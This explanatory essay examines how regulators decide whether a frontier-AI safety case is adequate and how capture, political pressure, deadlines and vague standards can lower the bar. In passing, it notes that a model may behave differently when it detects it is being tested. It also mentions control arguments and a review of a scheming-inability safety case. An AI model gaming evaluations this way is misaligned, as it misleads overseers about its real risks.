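# Regulatory capture when the regulator decides whether a safety case is adequate

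## Safety cases and who decides that one is adequate

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry adopted the method in 1965, eight years after the fire at the Windscale reactor. Offshore oil, the railways and high-rise housing adopted it later, after disasters of their own, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues recount in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025). More recently, researchers, governments and AI companies have taken an interest in safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time.

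In a safety case, the operator of a chemical plant, for example, argues that the plant is safe enough, and someone else has to decide whether the argument is good enough. Where the law requires only an "adequate" case, the regulator usually decides. The industry, and at times the government, may want a lower bar. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry's influence pulls regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. The room for capture depends on how much is left for the regulator to decide, which can be seen from what a safety case contains.

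### The four parts of a case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope specifies the system, safeguards, users and time period for which the case holds. The objectives define "safe enough". The arguments break the objectives into smaller claims that together imply them, and the evidence is the observable material that supports those claims, such as test results, expert judgements or records of how the company works.

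Buhl and colleagues give the example of a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) that anyone with a free account can use, while an AI monitor flags suspicious activity to staff. The objective is to keep the yearly probability of the system causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 10⁻⁷, or one in ten million. The developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause harm on that scale because it falls short of a set of capability "red lines". It cites the expert consultation behind the red lines, the results of capability tests, a report from outside testers who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how far better tools could improve the model after release. The safety case's scope includes a margin for such improvement, and the developer has to write a new case once the model exceeds that margin. Buhl and colleagues use the example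 to show how a safety case is structured, and do not claim that a case like this would be sound.

Unlike a file of test results, a safety case makes a claim about outcomes. A developer that reports running every test known to the industry has described its process, but it must still explain why passing those tests means that the risk is low enough.

### From the developer to the decision

The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer tests it, and a decision-maker accepts or refuses it. The reviewer may be a separate team in the company, an outside auditor or a regulator, and regulators often both review and decide. Buhl and colleagues note that for nuclear plants, petrochemical sites and railways, a regulator must approve the case before it licenses anyone to build or operate. Nuclear regulators also commonly comment on early drafts, so they have helped shape the document by the time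 they judge it.

A reviewer has to check whether the smaller claims imply the objective and whether the evidence supports those claims, which can include rerunning some of the developer's tests. The reviewer presumes that the system is unsafe until the argument succeeds, so doubt is supposed to count against the developer. But if the reviewer accepts a weak argument, the presumption is only a formality.

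Safety cases for frontier AI are so far mostly voluntary or proposed. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents them as one of the company's own new processes. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the commitments that six companies made to the White House on 3 December, which concern auditors, internal controls and board reviews. In the United States, a legal duty to satisfy the government with a safety case is still only an idea. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reported at the end of November that AI legislation there had largely stalled.

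### What "adequate" leaves open

Someone has to define "adequate" by deciding how much risk is tolerable, which arguments are admissible, what evidence is enough, and how confident the reviewer must be.

Buhl and colleagues expect early safety cases for frontier AI to use a broad objective, for instance that the system poses "no unacceptable risk". Two honest reviewers could interpret that phrase with risk tolerances a thousand times apart, and nobody could show from the text that either was wrong. A numerical objective, such as a risk of at most 10⁻⁷ a year, removes that ambiguity. If the developer's own best estimate is 10⁻⁵, everyone can see that the case has failed.

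However, the number settles much less than it seems to, partly because nobody can check it by observation. If such events occurred at random and at a constant rate, showing with 95% confidence that the rate was below 10⁻⁷ a year would take about 30 million years of operation without an event. (The chance of seeing no event in time *T* at rate *r* is e^(−*rT*), which falls to 5% when *rT* reaches about 3.) The safety case therefore has to support the number by argument, and the reviewer has to decide which arguments to accept.

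Researchers usually sort safety arguments for frontier AI into four families. An *inability* argument, as in the example above, rests on what the model cannot do. A *control* argument accepts that the model could cause serious harm and relies on outside measures to prevent it. A *trustworthiness* argument relies on the model reliably not causing harm, and a *deference* argument relies on the verdict of other AI systems. Buhl and colleagues regard only inability arguments as relatively well established, and they expect developers to run out of them as models cross more dangerous thresholds. Even if two regulators had the same objective of 10⁻⁷, one who insisted on inability arguments would then have to refuse the most capable models, while one who admitted control arguments would be relying on methods that nobody had stress-tested in the real world when Buhl and colleagues wrote.

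Some safety engineers would set a different standard. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that much of the work on frontier AI treats a model as safe because its developer found nothing wrong just before release. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that tests are only one step in showing this. In their view, a safety case should run from design to decommissioning, and one that rests on pre-release tests alone would be insufficient in any other safety-critical industry. They also warn of "paper safety", where the document merely confirms a decision the company has already made. The objection is serious, and a regulator who agreed with it would reject cases that a colleague might approve.

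The evidence is no easier to judge. Experts disagree about how much capability tests prove, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. In safety guidelines published in September 2026, OpenAI asks its staff to track whether models do this, according to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a Chinese news report. There is no settled practice for how many testers are enough, how much access they need or how many weeks they should have. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the guidance on using risk analyses in safety cases as underdeveloped, and adds that no safety case can rule out risks that nobody has thought of.

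The reviewer's confidence in the argument may matter more than the rest. Suppose, with invented figures, that a reviewer is 95% sure that a developer's argument is right and the yearly risk is 10⁻⁷, but that the risk is one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. The overall probability is then about 0.05 × 10⁻³, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year, which is about 500 times the objective. To bring the total close to 10⁻⁷, the reviewer would have to put the chance of a flawed argument at around one in ten thousand or less, and hardly anyone could honestly claim that about a new technology. A reviewer who accepts the case with less confidence is therefore accepting a higher risk than the case states.

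A reviewer also cannot look up how often accepted cases have turned out wrong. Practitioners mostly think safety cases work, but Habli and colleagues, who favour them, concede that industries adopt them because they look sensible rather than because of conclusive evidence.

### As low as reasonably practicable

British law has an older test for tolerable risk that does not use a fixed number. The duty-holder, the company or person who must control the risk, has to reduce it until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

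The test goes back to a 1949 case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, in which the Court of Appeal considered whether the owner of a mine should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. Lord Justice Asquith described a pair of scales, with the risk on one side and the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, on the other. The owner may omit the measure only by showing a "gross disproportion" between them, with the risk insignificant beside the sacrifice.

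ALARP is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which would reject a safeguard that costs £3 million and prevents harm worth £2 million. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, explains that under ALARP the company must install the safeguard unless the cost is *grossly* disproportionate to the benefit. Asquith's formula doesn't specify a ratio, so whether one and a half times is gross depends on who is judging.

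The test does limit the regulator. HSE's guidance for its staff on hazardous installations, *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, rules out accepting a less protective option because it is significantly cheaper. But it also allows that a measure ALARP would require at a new plant may not be reasonably practicable at an existing one, where fitting it costs more. Applied to AI, that reasoning could excuse a developer from adding a safeguard after a training run because it had become too expensive, even if it would have been cheap to add beforehand.

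Many industries combine ALARP with numerical risk thresholds. Buhl and colleagues describe a common scheme with three bands: a top band where the risk is unacceptable regardless of cost, a bottom band where no further effort is needed, and a middle band where the operator must do everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk. The thresholds set the boundaries of the bands, but within the middle band the reviewer must still weigh the risk against the cost of reducing it.

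### Who sets the bar

A legislature can set the threshold itself. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* (2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic has shown US lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government block a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Outside evaluators would report such a danger to the Commerce Department, which would take the evidence to a federal judge, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* (2026). The bill would specify the size of the harm but leave the judge to decide what "imminently" means. The government would have to show that a model is dangerous, whereas a safety-case regime requires the developer to show that it is safe.

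A standards body could instead decide whether a safety case is adequate. In July 2026, about a month after Washington shut down the Fable 5 model, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one modelled on Finra, the private organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight. Under the design described in TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* (2026), AI companies would fund the body, and independent experts would hold most seats on its board. Developers would submit models voluntarily at first, but later a model would have to pass the body's assessment before it could be deployed in the United States. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now plan to set up their own standards body by early 2027, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

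For now, developers mostly set their own standards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and offers guidelines for working towards them. Under those guidelines, Bu reports, a member of another team writes a dissenting report on each case, and each senior leader who reviews the case can veto the training run. Auditors get enough access to check the case. This is much better than nothing, but the case's author, the dissenter and the leaders with a veto all work for the company that wants to train the model. OpenAI has since proposed that every developer should prove its safeguards are adequate before a model crosses a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce it and what part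 governments would play.

In the older industries the regulator usually sets the objectives, and the law often lets it decide what they mean. One good reason is that a legislature that wrote detailed requirements for a fast-moving technology would probably get some of them wrong and then struggle to change them. Another is that developers know their systems better than any ministry does, so it makes sense for them to propose the safeguards and for a specialist body to judge the result. Buhl and colleagues think that both points apply strongly to frontier AI, though they grant that outsiders can check compliance with a precise rule more easily. A less flattering reason may be that legislators who would never agree on a numerical limit can often agree on a general term such as "adequate".

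The regulator's power over such wording can be considerable. Britain's regulations on major industrial hazards order operators to take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* treats this phrase as equivalent to ALARP, which allows cost to be weighed against risk, although the phrase read literally would seem to leave no room for cost. SHP Online's *legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* observes that the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 does not define "reasonably practicable" either, and HSE itself acknowledges that the courts have given little guidance since *Edwards*. Operators who want to know what the law requires will therefore probably start with HSE's *Assessing compliance with the law in individual cases* and similar documents, which HSE writes for its own inspectors.

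## What regulatory capture is and what it is not

A regulator that interprets "adequate" for itself may approve a weak safety case, one whose argument and evidence don't justify the confidence that the risk objective calls for. Capture could be the cause, as critics will probably claim, but an overworked reviewer or an impatient minister can lead to the same approval, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing about another.

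The modern theory of regulatory capture goes back to the economist George Stigler, who wrote in 1971 that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit". *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) still treats his article as the seminal work. Stigler was describing firms that want regulation because it keeps competitors out, and one of his examples was occupational licensing. Ernesto Dal Bó's 2006 literature review distinguishes a broad sense of "regulatory capture", which covers any process through which special interests affect what the state does, from a narrow one, which covers only regulated monopolies manipulating the agencies meant to control them.

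Stigler also proposed detecting capture by finding out who gains from a regulation and inferring its purpose from that. But almost any regulation benefits somebody, so anyone who looks for beneficiaries will nearly always find some.

### The Carpenter and Moss test

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a stricter standard. They call regulation captured only if an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns it away from the public interest and towards the industry's own. Under this standard, anyone alleging capture must give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute, and show that policy shifted away from it towards the industry's interest. The accuser must also show that the industry intended this shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

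Capture requires intent only on the industry's part, so an industry can capture a regulator who sincerely believes that the safety case is sound and has never accepted a gift. A single bad approval is not capture, because the definition requires a repeated pattern. A decision that benefits the industry is not enough either, since the benefit could be due to luck or the regulator's mistake, or be a side effect of a decision that was good for everyone.

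People have been skipping these steps for a long time. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote to a railroad president advising him not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney predicted that the older such a commission got, the more it would take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss point out that it is evidence only of what one interested observer predicted.

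Few allegations would pass their test. They think the one against the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline business, probably comes closest, but even there they find the industry's intent and action hard to prove. They accept that such a strict test may miss some real capture, but think over-diagnosis is far more common.

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study of US AI policy by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, uses a looser definition, under which capture is industry influence that leads to a policy outcome against the public interest, with no separate requirement of intent. If a developer sincerely but wrongly believes that its model is safe and persuades the regulator, that could count as capture under this definition but not under Carpenter and Moss's, because the developer did not knowingly push regulation away from the public interest. If developers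 are often sincere, as they may well be, the stricter definition will miss a good deal of harmful influence over safety cases.

The public interest is even harder to define. Carpenter suggested on ProMarket, an economics site, that researchers could look for it in the statutes Congress has passed, and ask whether special interests have moved policy away from the purposes of those statutes. This works badly when a statute requires only an "adequate" case, because both a lenient and a strict reading fit the text. Capture is therefore hardest to prove where the regulator has the most discretion, unless the regulator has published a risk objective that outsiders can compare with its decisions.

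Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when the public is still better off with the regulation than without it, and strong when abolishing or replacing the regulation would be better. They call it "corrosive" when it loosens regulation, whereas Stigler worried about firms getting regulation tightened to exclude rivals. If a regulator accepted inadequate safety cases from favoured developers but still stopped the most dangerous models, that would be weak, corrosive capture.

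### How an industry gets its way

*Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (Kwak, 2014) lists the familiar material routes to capture. An agency may depend on the firms it regulates for its funds. Firms may support legislators, who then press the agency through oversight committees, and officials may hope for better-paid jobs in the industry (the "revolving door"). Kwak thinks the US Office of Thrift Supervision was perhaps the worst offender before the financial crisis that began in 2007. It seemed to court fee-paying institutions with the promise of lax regulation, and it let the bank IndyMac backdate injections of capital to look sounder than it was. Threats can work too, and Carpenter and Moss cite models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but backs down when an industry threatens political or legal retaliation.

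Even a regulator who wants neither money nor a job from the developer needs information, and the developer has most of it. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) described how this goes wrong in US agencies, which must consider everything that anyone submits. Wagner explains that because the law doesn't limit these submissions, participants have an incentive to overwhelm the agency with complex material until only well-informed insiders can follow its decisions. A safety case thousands of pages long could have that effect even if every page were accurate. A developer can also withhold information the regulator needs.

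There is little sign so far of such flooding in public consultations on AI. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, analysed 2,664 comments on 40 US government consultations. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone lead to information capture. This result may not apply to safety cases, because critics can answer the industry in a public consultation, whereas a safety case comes from one developer and may contain secrets that no critic is allowed to see.

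An outlook that regulators share with industry is harder to detect than money or paperwork. Engstrom (2013) describes a "creeping colonization of ideas", in which an industry somehow convinces regulators to think as it does. Kwak calls this cultural capture. According to ProMarket, he identified three mechanisms: regulators are more likely to adopt the positions of people they see as part of their own group, people of higher status, and people they know socially.

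Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, gives the example of Barbara Smiley, a Californian who sued Citibank in 1992 over credit card late fees that she said broke California law. During the litigation, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulated national banks, proposed a rule that late fees were "interest". Under federal law, this meant that only the rules of South Dakota, where Citibank had placed its card business, applied. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. Kwak doesn't claim that this proves capture. Freeing banks from fifty sets of state rules might have made credit cheaper, and the regulator might have read the statute that way. He admits that the hard part of his work was telling cultural capture from plain ideology.

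### What AI policy experts reported in 2024

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with AI policy experts, most of them in the United States, including a congressional staffer, academics and think-tank researchers. They showed the interviewees a table of possible mechanisms of influence and asked which mattered most. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, advocacy such as private meetings and dinners in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Influence through status and through the media came up in 7 each. Only one expert mentioned the information overload that Wagner describes.

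The experts used "agenda-setting" to mean influence over which questions policymakers ask. Companies held workshops on what the main risks were and promoted their own voluntary policies as a model for regulation. They also told policymakers that the United States had to avoid regulating general-purpose AI to win an "arms race" with China. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight over technical details, where officials who argue on the companies' terms feel that they are losing. That is worrying for safety cases, because reviewing one largely means arguing over technical details that the developer knows best.

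Some of the experts did not think the revolving door between government and industry was a major problem yet, while others expected it to become one once there were rules to interpret. One expert compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because most credible leaders on AI policy either had ties to industry or wanted a job there after government.

Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that capture would lead to weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation to affect competition, although that is what most commentators on AI mean by capture. Most interviewees did not think industry had already captured US policy, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that it had.

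The interviews record what informed people believed about influence, so they can't show that a meeting changed a decision. The number of experts who named a channel doesn't measure its strength, especially as the interviewer had supplied the list of channels. Wei and colleagues did not sample at random, and they contacted nobody then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI, so the companies' account of their intentions is missing. No regulator in the United States, Britain or the European Union was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the experts were mostly talking about lobbying over future laws and could not describe how anyone had approved a safety case. The experts also had no common view of the public interest. Asked what regulation should achieve, they named 14 goals, and only preventing harm came up in most of the interviews.

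### Weak approvals without capture

A reviewer may understand a safety case, check it properly and still miss a flaw. A later disaster would not prove that the regulator had been captured because, as Kwak notes, a sound decision can turn out badly. Random errors should sometimes go against the developer, so a regulator that errs only in the developer's favour deserves suspicion. But the developer writes the case and chooses much of the evidence, so even an honest reviewer will probably err in its favour more often than against it.

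Other regulators lack the staff or the skill to find the flaw. One expert told Wei and colleagues about racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook. The expert said enforcers had let technology companies break old rules, sometimes for ten years, because they did not understand what was happening and could not apply the rules online. Facebook may have benefited, but that alone isn't evidence of capture. The case would be different if an industry had lobbied to cut the regulator's budget, or had hired away its reviewers to weaken it, because the industry would have caused the incapacity.

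A regulator or legislature can also decide openly to accept more risk. Suppose it raises the permitted yearly probability of a catastrophe from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, publishes its reasons and applies the new limit to every developer. A safety case that supports 10⁻⁵ then meets the standard, and critics who think the decision reckless can see it and challenge it. If the regulator instead keeps 10⁻⁷ as the official limit but approves a case that supports only 10⁻⁵, outsiders may never learn that it has accepted more risk. An open change may still be a product of capture if the industry pushed for it knowing that it was against the public interest.

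Political direction is instruction or pressure from elected or appointed government, and it can occur without any industry involvement. A minister may want a model approved before an election or for a military programme, and may order the approval or press for it informally in a phone call. Depending on the law, this may be a proper use of the minister's powers or a breach of the regulator's independence.

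### When ministers press for approval

Suppose ministers tell a regulator to approve a frontier model because the country's security, or its lead over rivals, depends on it. There are reasonable arguments for and against calling this capture.

The case for "no" starts with the fact that voters choose governments to weigh safety against other goods, and nobody elected the regulator. Carpenter and Moss note that some people regard the repeated decisions of elected representatives as the most legitimate measure of the public interest. They also think that deregulation through electorally sanctioned channels is less likely to be capture than deregulation by an agency, whose actions voters have not expressly approved. The industry also caused none of the shift if ministers relied on their own intelligence and would have done the same had the developer kept quiet.

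One reason to call this capture is that the ministers may have got their argument from the industry. Wei and colleagues found that companies regularly put the "arms race" claim to policymakers. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists the national interest among the narratives most often used to rationalise capture. An elected politician's approval doesn't rule out capture either. Carpenter and Moss include the capture of legislatures in their definition, and Stigler's classic examples were mostly laws that legislatures had passed. An industry that persuades a minister to press the regulator uses much the same route that Kwak describes for legislators.

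The evidence for "yes" has a gap. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, Birhane and colleagues worked from news articles around large global AI events. Such articles can show that an argument is common, but they can hardly show that ministers acted on it because a company made it, since governments worried about rival powers long before AI companies existed.

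Ministerial pressure is therefore not capture in itself. Under the Carpenter and Moss test, it becomes part of capture if the industry supplied or amplified the argument, knowing that approval would harm the public interest, and this helped to change what ministers repeatedly did. Amplification alone is weak evidence, because a company may simply be applauding a decision ministers had already made. Pressure without industry involvement can do just as much damage, since people exposed to a dangerous model bear the same risk whoever asked for its approval. However, a remedy for capture such as banning regulators from taking industry jobs would not restrain the minister.

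### Four invented approvals

A hypothetical regulator has a published objective of 10⁻⁷ a year. A developer submits a safety case that rests on ten days of capability tests, which is too short to support the claim, and makes the usual request for a quick decision. The regulator approves the case, then does the same for the developer's next four models. Versions of this example differ only in why the regulator accepted ten days of tests.

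| Why the regulator accepted the tests | Verdict under Carpenter and Moss | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody on its staff could judge how long the tests needed to be | Incapacity | Staffing records, and review notes with no questions about the length of the tests |
| The developer knew that ten days was too short and persuaded the director otherwise | Capture | The developer's internal messages, compared with what it told the director |
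| A minister ordered approval in the national interest, on the advice of officials who had not heard from the developer | Political direction | The minister's order, the officials' advice and a log of their contacts |
| A minister gave the same order, but the officials had relied on a briefing in which the developer knowingly invented a rival's lead | Capture through the minister, if the briefing changed the decision | Drafts of the briefing, the developer's own information about the rival, and the officials' earlier advice |

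The published decisions could be identical in all four cases. Carpenter and Moss could no longer call the second case capture if the developer had sincerely believed that ten days was enough, even though the regulator would have approved the same weak safety case for the same reason. Whether the fourth case is capture depends on what the minister would have done without the briefing, which even the minister may not know.

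Much of the decisive evidence is in company and ministry files that outsiders seldom see. If the regulator published its decisions and the main evidence behind them, outsiders could still compare how it treats different developers. A regulator that can't judge how long a test should run can be expected to accept a ten-day test from anyone. If it accepts one from a well-connected developer but refuses the same test from a small developer without government connections, lack of skill is a poor explanation, and investigators would have good reason to ask for the correspondence.

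## How an undefined standard lets pressure change a decision

A regulator can approve a weak safety case without misreading the evidence or breaking the law. If the law requires an "adequate" case without defining the term, several standards are defensible, and a regulator under pressure can choose one of the lower ones. Pressure from a developer, a minister or the regulator's own deadlines works in much the same way.

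### Several lawful bars

The bar is easiest to picture as a required level of confidence, meaning the probability that a safety case's argument adequately supports its claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare a safety case with a weather forecast. If a forecaster's predictions of sunny days have been right 19 times out of 20, people can have 95% confidence in the next one. Engineering standards for car electronics and aircraft software specify how much assurance work a given level of risk calls for. Frontier AI had no such standard when Barrett and colleagues wrote, so developers had to decide for themselves how much was enough.

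Suppose a regulator can defensibly read "adequate" as requiring any confidence level from 0.80 to 0.95, and a developer's safety case supports a confidence level of 0.85. If the regulator required 0.90, it would refuse the case. If pressure led it to lower the requirement to 0.84, it would approve the same case on the same evidence, and either decision would be lawful.

Suppose developers submit 20 cases, with scores evenly spaced from 0.755 to 0.945. Suppose also that the scores are well calibrated, so that 85% of systems with a score of 0.85 are safe enough. The expected number of unsafe approvals is then the sum, over all approved cases, of one minus the score.

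| Required confidence | Cases approved | Expected unsafe approvals | Expected safe systems refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 17.0 |
| 0.90 | 5 | 0.38 | 12.4 |
| 0.84 | 11 | 1.16 | 7.2 |
| 0.80 | 15 | 1.88 | 3.9 |

Lowering the bar from 0.90 to 0.84 roughly doubles the approvals and triples the expected number of unsafe ones. The six extra systems have an average 13% chance of being unsafe, compared with 7.5% for the five that pass at either bar. But about five of the six would be safe, so a regulator who prefers 0.84 isn't obviously wrong.

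The right bar depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If the harm from a wrong approval is *H* and the harm from a wrong refusal is *B*, approval is worthwhile when the confidence exceeds *H*/(*H* + *B*). A bar of 0.90 is therefore right if a wrong approval is 9 times as bad as a wrong refusal, and 0.84 is right if it is about 5 times as bad. Bars from 0.80 to 0.95 correspond to ratios from 4 to 19, and reasonable people could easily disagree by that much about a useful but dangerous technology.

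A little pressure is enough to change the ratio. Suppose a regulator who would otherwise require 0.90 starts to count the harm from a wrong approval at 60% of its full weight, perhaps because the harm lies years ahead. That change alone lowers the requirement to about 0.84.

### What a refusal costs the regulator

When a regulator refuses a model, the developer loses revenue at once and can complain to the press and the minister. The people the model would have harmed don't know who they are, so they can't defend the refusal. A wrong approval may do no visible damage for a long time. If a model's yearly risk of catastrophe is 10⁻⁵ when the limit is 10⁻⁷, the chance of ten years without a catastrophe is still 99.99%.

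This imbalance can bias even a public-spirited regulator who takes no bribes, as Leaver (2007) showed in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*. In Leaver's model, the regulator also cares about its professional reputation, and only the firm knows whether a decision was a mistake. The firm threatens to publicise mistakes that hurt it and keeps quiet about mistakes in its favour. Able regulators don't mind this, because they make fewer mistakes. Less able regulators have a reason to be generous, since nobody will hear about a generous mistake. If they were always generous, though, a tough decision would be a sure sign of ability, and they would all want to make one. In equilibrium they are sometimes tough, but they are still generous too often.

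Leaver tested the model on the American state commissions that regulate electricity prices. When a utility's costs fall, its commission should review its prices, which the utility would rather avoid. If utilities were corrupting commissioners, longer terms of office should make reviews rarer, because commissioners with long terms are cheaper to bribe. If commissioners were only avoiding criticism, longer terms should make reviews more common. The data contradicted the corruption theory and were consistent with fear of criticism. Increasing terms from five years to six was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the chance of a review where operating costs were lowest, and with savings of around $20 a year for the average household.

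However, an overly lenient safety decision, unlike a slightly high electricity price, can cause an accident, which may reveal the regulator's mistake without the firm's help. Leaver's result therefore probably applies best to harms that are slow, rare or hard to trace.

In 1992 Congress set deadlines for drug reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more staff. The agency risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees if it missed its targets. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, point out that such a penalty is certain and comes quickly, while an agency may not suffer for a poor decision until much later, if at all.

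Researchers found that FDA approvals clustered just before review deadlines. Priority drugs had a six-month deadline, and the FDA was about eight times as likely to approve a drug still under review in the sixth month as in the fourth. Before the deadlines existed, approval was less likely in the sixth month than in the fourth. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline later had 3.3 times the odds of receiving a new severe warning on the label, and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal, compared with other drugs.

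Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found surges in drug approvals where no official deadline applied. Regulators in the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea issued 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than twice the average for other months. Approvals also rose before Thanksgiving in the United States and before the Lunar New Year in East Asia. Drugs approved during these surges had more adverse effects in American and European records. Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators err towards approval because anyone can count approvals immediately, while an approved drug's harms may take years to appear.

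No one in these studies directly observed a reviewer applying a lower standard. Cohen and colleagues note that other researchers have challenged the findings on formal deadlines. Reviews of more difficult drugs might also happen to finish close to a deadline, although both studies controlled for several differences between drugs. The rush may have done good overall if the regulators had previously been too strict. Still, I would expect an AI regulator to feel similar pressure if its budget or reputation depended on how many models it approved on time.

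### Why outsiders can't show that the bar moved

If critics challenge the approval of the 0.85 case in court, the judge will ask whether "adequate" could mean 0.84, and it could. Legislators who summon the regulator will hear the same answer. Buhl and colleagues note that the public may not even see the whole safety case. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that relying on safety cases may create a false sense of safety. That danger is greater if people assume every approved case met the same standard.

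The results of the approvals would also be a poor guide to the regulator's bar, even if the public could learn which approved systems in the example were unsafe. If the 20 cases are independent, a regulator with a bar of 0.84 would have no unsafe approvals about 29% of the time, and one with a bar of 0.90 would have at least one about 32% of the time. People would notice that approvals had risen from 5 to 11, but they might credit the developers with better safety work.

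*How safe are new drugs?*, a study of Canadian drug approvals, found that the share of new drugs that eventually left the market for safety reasons stayed level across four five-year periods between 1990 and 2009. This suggested that standards had held steady. But from 1998 to 2011, reports of adverse reactions rose by 799% while prescriptions rose by only 107%. One possible explanation was that the review before approval had become less stringent, but the researchers could not tell without the regulator's internal documents.

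If the regulator in the example had published its bar of 0.90 and each case's score, anyone could have seen that 0.85 was too low. To approve the case, the regulator would have had to break its own standard in public or lower it for every developer. A minister could still have demanded a lower bar, but would have had to defend it openly.

The pressure might then shift to the score. Barrett and colleagues examined a small part of a safety case on cyber misuse, with seven components that all had to hold. To reach 95% confidence in that part, they needed 99.3% confidence in each component. Multiplying seven confidences of 97.7% gives a score of 0.85, and multiplying seven of 98.5% gives 0.90. A reviewer who wanted the case to pass could therefore raise the score from 0.85 to 0.90 by adding less than one percentage point to each judgement, and an outsider could hardly prove that this was unreasonable.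 These figures assume that the components are independent. An argument with several separate lines of support might be less sensitive to such small changes.

### Other ways to lower the bar

Besides the required confidence, pressure can act on the tolerable risk, the admissible arguments and the evidence.

The tolerable risk can stay at 10⁻⁷ a year while the developer narrows the scope. A safety case might cover only business customers, for six months, with monitoring switched on. The risk within that scope could be acceptable, but the case would offer little reassurance if the developer also let its own staff use the model without monitoring. A developer can also weaken the claim. Barrett and colleagues explain that one can claim with less confidence that a system poses no cyber risk, or with more confidence only that the probability of a certain amount of harm is below a stated figure.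 A case that falls short of a published confidence threshold of 0.90 may therefore meet it by making a weaker claim.

The scope of a safety case can be hard to establish even when nobody is trying to narrow it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an attempt to review Google DeepMind's argument that a model was incapable of scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims of its own. The reviewers read the safety case, the company's safety framework and its published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on the release of Gemini 2.5 or had intended it as research. A reviewer who doesn't know which decision a case supports can't judge whether its scope is wide enough, though the uncertainty here isn't evidence of pressure.

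Pressure on the regulator over which arguments to accept will probably grow as models become too capable for developers to argue that they are unable to cause serious harm. A developer might then argue that a new model is safe because it differs little from one the regulator has already approved. That can be a good argument if the earlier approval was sound and the differences are small, but the regulator has to check both.

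A regulator that lacks evidence can grant conditional approval and ask for the missing tests later. That suits the lifelong safety case that Feakins and colleagues favour, but in practice the regulator may never revisit the approval. *Comparison of the new Japanese legislation for expedited approval of regenerative medicine* cites delays or discrepancies in meeting the conditions for more than a third of the European Union's conditional drug approvals. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration Approvals* reports that the evidence companies promise to produce after approval in the United States has not consistently arrived quickly enough to inform treatment.

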